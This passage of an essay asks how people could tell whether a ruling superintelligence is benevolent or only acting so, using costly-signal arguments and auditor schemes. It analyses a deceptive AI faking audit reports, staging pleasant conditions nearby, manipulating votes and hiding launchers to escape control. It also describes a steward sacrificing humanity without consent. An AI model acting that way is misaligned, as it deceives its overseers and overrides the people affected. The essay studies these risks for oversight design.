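| Weak Utopia | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as space full of human civilizations whose members live safer and more fulfilling lives than people do now |
| Pretty Good | It is at least as good as space full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
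| Conscious Meh | It is worse than that but no worse than empty space, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than empty space |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows |

Bensinger asked Soares how likely each grade was in several scenarios. If people aimed a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, Soares thought a Strong Utopia was almost certain, with less than a 0.5% chance of each other grade. If they built one with the wrong aims, he put the odds at nine to one in favor of Unconscious Meh over Conscious Meh. He called these numbers very rough and off-the-cuff.

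On these figures, the uses of space would be excellent evidence. A Strong Utopia would have at least a 97% chance of appearing under the first superintelligence and less than a 0.5% chance under the second. Seeing one would therefore favor the first by a likelihood ratio above 190, enough to raise its probability from 50% to over 99%.

But Soares's two superintelligences don't quite match the steward and the keeper. A steward only needs to have the good of its subjects among its final aims, so it could be mistaken about what is good and bring about a future several grades below the best. MacAskill (2025) similarly argues in *Better Futures* that a future in which humanity survives can still fall far short of what was possible.

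People might also misjudge how good an outcome is. Soares expects the best future to look "unrecognizably alien", because it would contain new kinds of minds that realize human ideals better than human brains can. Someone who saw a Strong Utopia taking shape might be horrified and wish for a Weak Utopia full of humans.

### Four things a ruler might build

A superintelligence could fill its territory with varied, flourishing lives. It could also produce what Forethought calls hedonium, which is matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Hedonium would probably repeat one experience endlessly. Other options are to leave the stars as untouched reserves or to build structures with no one in them. A superintelligence might have a reason to choose any of these whether or not it was benevolent.

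| Use | Why a steward might choose it | Why a keeper might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied, flourishing lives | It values variety, or people asked for it | People can see it, and it wins their trust |
| Uniform pleasure | It thinks that only the total amount of pleasure matters | The process it values happens to feel good |
| Untouched reserves | People have not yet decided what they want | It is saving the energy for itself |
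| Structures with no one in them | They gather energy or guard other stars | They serve its final aim |

Many researchers expect a superintelligence with the wrong aims to build structures with no one in them. *Losing the Future*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, points out that the computer Deep Blue plays chess without being conscious. Its best guess is that a superintelligence could reshape the universe without consciousness too. Pleasure and pain are one way to make a mind repeat or avoid certain actions, but probably not the most efficient.

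Soares imagines a mindless time machine that takes random actions and then checks whether the future is full of paperclips. If it isn't, the machine resets the universe and tries other actions. The future that remains will contain probes that spread paperclip factories across space and defend them well, even though nothing planned them.

A benevolent superintelligence would also need plenty of unconscious machinery, so finding some would prove little. Flourishing lives would be better evidence of benevolence, especially in a galaxy the ruler never expected anyone to inspect, since they would not be there for show. Soares thinks that unconscious beings with a long history and a strange culture might have value, so even knowing that they were unconscious would not settle how good that use of resources was.

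### What shows from outside

Astronomers could detect some uses from a distance, because a structure that captures starlight must eventually release as much energy as it takes in. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how hot such structures would be. If a closed shell surrounds a star of radius R* and surface temperature T*, at a distance R from its center, the shell's temperature is

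T = T* × √(R* / R)

A shell around the Sun at Earth's distance would be about 120 °C if it radiated only outward. Its temperature would be the same whether it contained living things, computers running happy digital people, or computers that only counted paperclips.

Some activities would look different because a structure that sends much of its energy away in an orderly form, such as a radio beam, has less heat to get rid of. In the ideal case, the shell at Earth's distance would cool to about −110 °C. So a shell that powered laser launches might look colder than one that powered minds.

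The number of layers could also be a clue. Living things benefit from several shells, with the outer ones using heat from the inner ones, while computers that run on the theoretical minimum of energy gain nothing from this. But Wright notes that less efficient computers might benefit from extra layers too, so a nested structure need not contain anything alive. He concludes that a structure's purpose changes its main properties by only a small factor. This helps astronomers who search for aliens, since they don't have to guess what the aliens want, but it also makes it harder to infer a superintelligence's motives from the heat its structures give off.

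A promise to leave stars alone would be much easier to check, because a star surrounded by machinery dims in visible light and glows in the infrared. If a ruler said it was holding a thousand nearby stars in reserve, people with their own telescopes could see if it was using those stars on a large scale. They would probably miss a few small machines, or guards like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes.

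### Waiting two million years for bad news

Forethought illustrates the problem of distance with a bargain between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl wants more copies of himself, and Andy wants more hedonium. Each agrees to produce what the other wants. Computers running hedonium would probably look much the same from space as computers running copies of Earl, so Earl may never find out whether Andy is keeping his word. If he does find out, the news will be about two million years old, and he will have been making hedonium for Andy all that time.

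People watching a ruler are in Earl's position. News from more than 100 light years away takes over a century to arrive. Ivliev put the number of star systems within that distance at roughly 10,000, about a billionth of the ten trillion stars that Bostrom counted in the Virgo Supercluster.

The number of stars need not defeat an inspector, because a random sample can be small. If a ruler misused a tenth of its stars, the chance that n reliable inspections would all miss the misuse is

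0.9ⁿ

With 44 inspections, this falls below 1%. But the inspectors must choose the stars at random from the whole territory, after the ruler has begun to use them. For a typical star in the supercluster, the trip and the reply would each take tens of millions of years. If the inspectors instead sample only the 10,000 nearest systems, the ruler can make those pleasant and do as it likes with the rest.

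### Disagreement about what counts as a mind

Even an inspector who could examine every chip in a distant computer might not know whether it contained conscious minds. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) survey theories of consciousness in *From cacophony to hierarchy* and find no agreement on the principles or measurements people should use to attribute consciousness, even to living things. They sort the theories by the level of detail that is decisive in each: how a system behaves, what computations produce the behavior, what physical pattern of cause and effect exists in the hardware, whether the system maintains itself as an organism does, or how an organism interacts with its surroundings.

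A copy of a human mind running on ordinary chips might pass a test of its behavior and computations but fail any of the others. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines a person's confidence in each level with evidence about a particular system. When they applied it to current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this is not a measured range for the true probability, because they chose the assumptions to show how much the result depends on them.

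Two inspectors could disagree just as widely about a star that hosts 10²⁵ digital people. From the same chips and programs, one might expect most of these people to be conscious and call the result Pretty Good, while the other might think they aren't conscious and call it Unconscious Meh.

Even the number of people might be disputed. Chandaria and colleagues discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's question of how many subjects a single AI system supports. One could count the underlying model, each piece of hardware, each conversation, or a character that persists across conversations. A ruler that wanted an impressive population could choose the highest count.

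Asking the inhabitants would not show whether they have good lives. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) concludes that a system's statements about its own experience are not reliable evidence either way. A superintelligence could fill the computers around a star with programs that give moving accounts of their happy lives but feel nothing.

A superintelligence might discover the correct theory of consciousness, but people would then be judging their ruler by a theory it had given them. They could test some of the theory's predictions on their own experience, such as which changes to a brain make a pain disappear. A theory that passed all those tests could still be wrong about computers, which differ from brains in most of the ways that the existing theories disagree about. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) predicts that governments will face decisions about how to treat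 AI systems within several years, and offers little optimism that the science will be settled by then.

### An auditor on every probe

In an August 2026 article, Forethought proposes overseeing distant settlements by sending a guardian on each probe. It calls this guardian a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a state that does little more than protect people and enforce contracts. The nightwatchman would protect property and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale and anything that might destroy the universe, so it would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in the settlement. To do this, it or a delegate it trusted would have to audit how people used computers and other resources.

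The watchmen could also solve Earl's problem if he and Andy asked them to check and enforce their bargain. Neither would then have to wait two million years to learn that the other had cheated. No probe could leave a settlement without its own copy of the watchman. People could still change the rules, for example by voting for a new prohibition and sending it to every settlement that messages could still reach.

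Forethought acknowledges several drawbacks. The rules would be very hard to escape, so bad rules could block moral and social progress everywhere. If the rules were too easy to change, someone might corrupt them. The watchmen might also have to monitor every large industrial site, which some people would consider a serious loss of freedom or privacy. Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although nothing would then prevent suffering within each galaxy.

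If the settlements keeping watch are identical, they might also share a flaw. Suppose any one design has a 1% chance of being dangerously flawed. If every settlement uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are flawed. With ten independent designs, the chance that all are flawed is one in 10²⁰, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%. If a single rogue settlement could set off vacuum decay, using ten designs would be worse than using one.

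Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. It hopes people will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably keep to such limits.

The scheme assumes that people choose the auditor's design, but a ruling superintelligence would probably build the auditor that people relied on to judge it. Both a steward's auditor and a keeper's would report flourishing lives, the first because those lives existed and the second because the keeper wanted people to believe they did. If each sends a good report 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reports give people no evidence about which kind of ruler they have.

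People could ask the ruler for a mathematical proof that the auditor reports honestly, since they could check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But the proof would cover only the software. People would also need to confirm that the probe carried that software and that nobody could replace it during the next million years. They would have to do all this with tools the ruler couldn't tamper with. Even an honest auditor looking for suffering would need a way to tell which computations can suffer.

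### One good star in ten trillion

People can check conditions on Earth without an auditor. If they are healthy and free to do as they like, and nearby settlements are equally pleasant, it would be natural to take this as a sign of how the ruler treats everyone.

A keeper could do all of this with a tiny fraction of its resources. If it seeks to control the Virgo Supercluster and sets aside one star for happy humans, it gives up one part in 10¹³ of its resources. It would gain more than it gave up if the humans' trust raised its chance of staying in power by more than about one in ten trillion. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, and at 100 billion stars each, one star is one part in 2 × 10²¹ of the total.

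The keeper could be far more generous and still lose little, since giving a star to each of eight billion people would take 0.08% of the supercluster. Good treatment nearby is therefore very weak evidence of how the keeper behaves elsewhere.

A steward would also have nearly the whole supercluster left over. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of Soares's essay predicts that humanity will have far more cosmic resources than it could use for the welfare of everyone now alive. The commenter expects to run out of selfish wishes almost immediately and would leave the rest of the cosmos for the welfare of other minds. Under either ruler, then, existing people's comfort depends on only a tiny share of the stars, so it would not show how the rest were being used.

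A sign is convincing only if a keeper would lose more by giving it than it could gain by pretending. Suppose distrustful people would have a 1% chance of removing their ruler, and the sign would eliminate that risk. A keeper would then give the sign unless it had to give up more than about 1% of everything it hoped to hold. In the supercluster, that is 100 billion stars, more than anyone on Earth could inspect.

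### When a benevolent use is terrible for the people watching

People could also make the opposite mistake and take cruelty toward themselves as proof that the ruler cares about nobody. A steward that holds the total view might sacrifice everyone alive to create far more future people, a problem called the astronomical sacrifice dilemma. If the stars could support as many good lives as Bostrom estimated, almost any delay in reaching them seems worse than the loss of everyone on Earth.

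Bostrom estimates that each second of delay loses 10²⁹ digital lives. At that rate, a delay of less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds prevents as many lives as there are people today. On his lower estimate, which counts only biological humans, that delay is still less than a thousandth of a second.

The conflict could arise even if people wanted only sunlight. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, collectors around the Sun gather enough energy in six hours to launch probes to all the galaxies within range. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so leaving Earth its sunlight would prolong the launches by about 20 microseconds. At Bostrom's lower rate, that delay would prevent at most about two billion lives, fewer than the eight billion people the sunlight keeps alive. At his higher rate, which includes digital people, it would prevent 2 × 10²⁴. Whether a steward spared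 humanity or let it freeze could therefore depend on whether it thought digital people were possible.

The superintelligence might offer to copy everyone into a computer first, but asking for their consent would take time. At the higher rate, a one-day vote would prevent nearly 10³⁴ lives.

One objection is that such a steward would always have a larger future to protect, so it would keep sacrificing each generation for later ones and nobody would ever enjoy the result. This would be a serious problem if resources were endless, but the number of reachable galaxies is limited and energy eventually runs out, so at some point further sacrifice would gain nothing. The people who lived before then would still bear the sacrifices.

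Extra concern for existing people wouldn't be enough to protect them. To leave Earth its sunlight at the higher rate, a steward would have to give each living person about 270 trillion times as much weight as a future one. Moral uncertainty wouldn't help much either if the steward multiplied each view's stakes by its confidence in that view. It would favor the sacrifice even with one-in-a-trillion confidence in the total view. Living people would be safer under a steward that refused to kill its subjects whatever the benefit, or one that didn't regard the absence of future people as a loss.

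The dilemma also makes good treatment harder to interpret. A keeper, by definition, keeps humans alive. Suppose that all keepers also keep them comfortable, but one steward in five would sacrifice them for future lives. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the ruler was a steward should then lower it to 44% on finding that everyone is comfortable. To know whether they are safe, people need to learn what their ruler would refuse to do to them, and they can't infer that from its concern for all possible beings.

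### Signs that a keeper could not easily afford

People might learn more from how a ruler makes decisions than from what it builds. Signs of benevolence could include asking for their consent, letting them inspect its work, accepting their refusals, delaying irreversible steps until they agree, and showing restraint toward other civilizations. The table roughly shows how much each sign would take from a keeper that wanted the whole supercluster for itself.

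| Sign | Share of its prospects that a keeper would lose | Could people on Earth check it? |
|---|---|---|
| One star kept for happy humans | 0.00000000001% | Yes |
| No use of distant stars for a thousand years | About 0.0001% | For nearby stars |
| A star for every living person | 0.08% | Only over many centuries |
| Every inhabited system left alone | 10% if one system in ten has life, almost nothing if life is very rare | For nearby stars |
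| Inspection, with no power to act on the results | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Real power to refuse, with a 30% chance that people would use it | 30% | Partly, before launch |

Waiting before taking irreversible steps is weaker evidence of benevolence than it seems. A benevolent superintelligence would wait if it followed the proposal for a long reflection, but one that wanted to keep the resources for itself could also wait and lose almost nothing. The wait would be much stronger evidence if people could make it permanent.

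How a superintelligence treats other civilizations would show whether it is benevolent only in some cases. Soares expects little violence between advanced civilizations that meet in space, whatever their values, because both sides would have reached the limits of technology and would gain more from trade than from a long war. He imagines trading peacefully with a species of ant-people who would gladly kill humans if they could. Peace with a strong neighbor is therefore almost no evidence that a superintelligence is benevolent.

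How a superintelligence treats a weak neighbor would be a better test. Soares hopes that humanity's descendants would not be cruel to aliens who could not fight back, and that they would use trade to protect a defenseless species from the ant-people. If life is rare, however, a keeper could spare every inhabited planet and give up almost nothing. A steward might also look less generous than people expect. Soares doubts that a civilization with three times as many stars as its neighbor should give away a third of them to make the shares equal, because he expects it to use them better than the neighbor would.

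A keeper would lose far more by giving people the power to refuse. If people could stop its plans, and there were a 30% chance that they would, the keeper could expect to lose 30% of everything it wanted. Suppose that 40% of stewards but only 2% of keepers would hand over such power. Someone who thought a ruler was 50% likely to be a steward would raise that to 95% after seeing it hand over the power. If the ruler kept the power, the estimate would fall only to 38%, because a steward might also keep it for fear that rebels would use it or that people would reject something good. Soares thinks a superintelligence with the right aims might well set up some safeguards and hand many choices about the future back to humans.

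A keeper could reduce its risk by persuading people to agree. If this prevented 99 of every 100 refusals, its expected loss would fall from 30% to 0.3%. That is still 30 billion times what it would lose by setting aside one star for happy humans, so even a manipulated vote would put more at stake than providing a pleasant solar system. But people would learn much less from it than from an unmanipulated vote, because many more keepers would be willing to take the risk.

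People may also approve plans that they don't understand. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that it would be hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them. Refusing a plan takes less understanding than giving instructions, so if nothing irreversible can happen without approval, people can reject any plan they don't understand, at the risk of losing something wonderful.

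Forethought recommends expiry dates for new global institutions. Applying one to the ruler's authority too would protect people if they had approved the ruler by mistake. A steward might accept having to step down unless people renewed its mandate, while a keeper could lose everything it had not already secured.

These powers matter only if the ruler cannot ignore them. If people refuse something small and the ruler complies, they learn little, because a patient keeper would comply too. They would have better evidence if they controlled something the ruler needed, such as the launchers. These would be in the solar system, where people could inspect them, and the ruler's claim to every distant galaxy would depend on them. People would need control before the first launch, and it would fail if the ruler had hidden another launcher, since a single 30-gram replicator might be enough to begin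 settling a galaxy.
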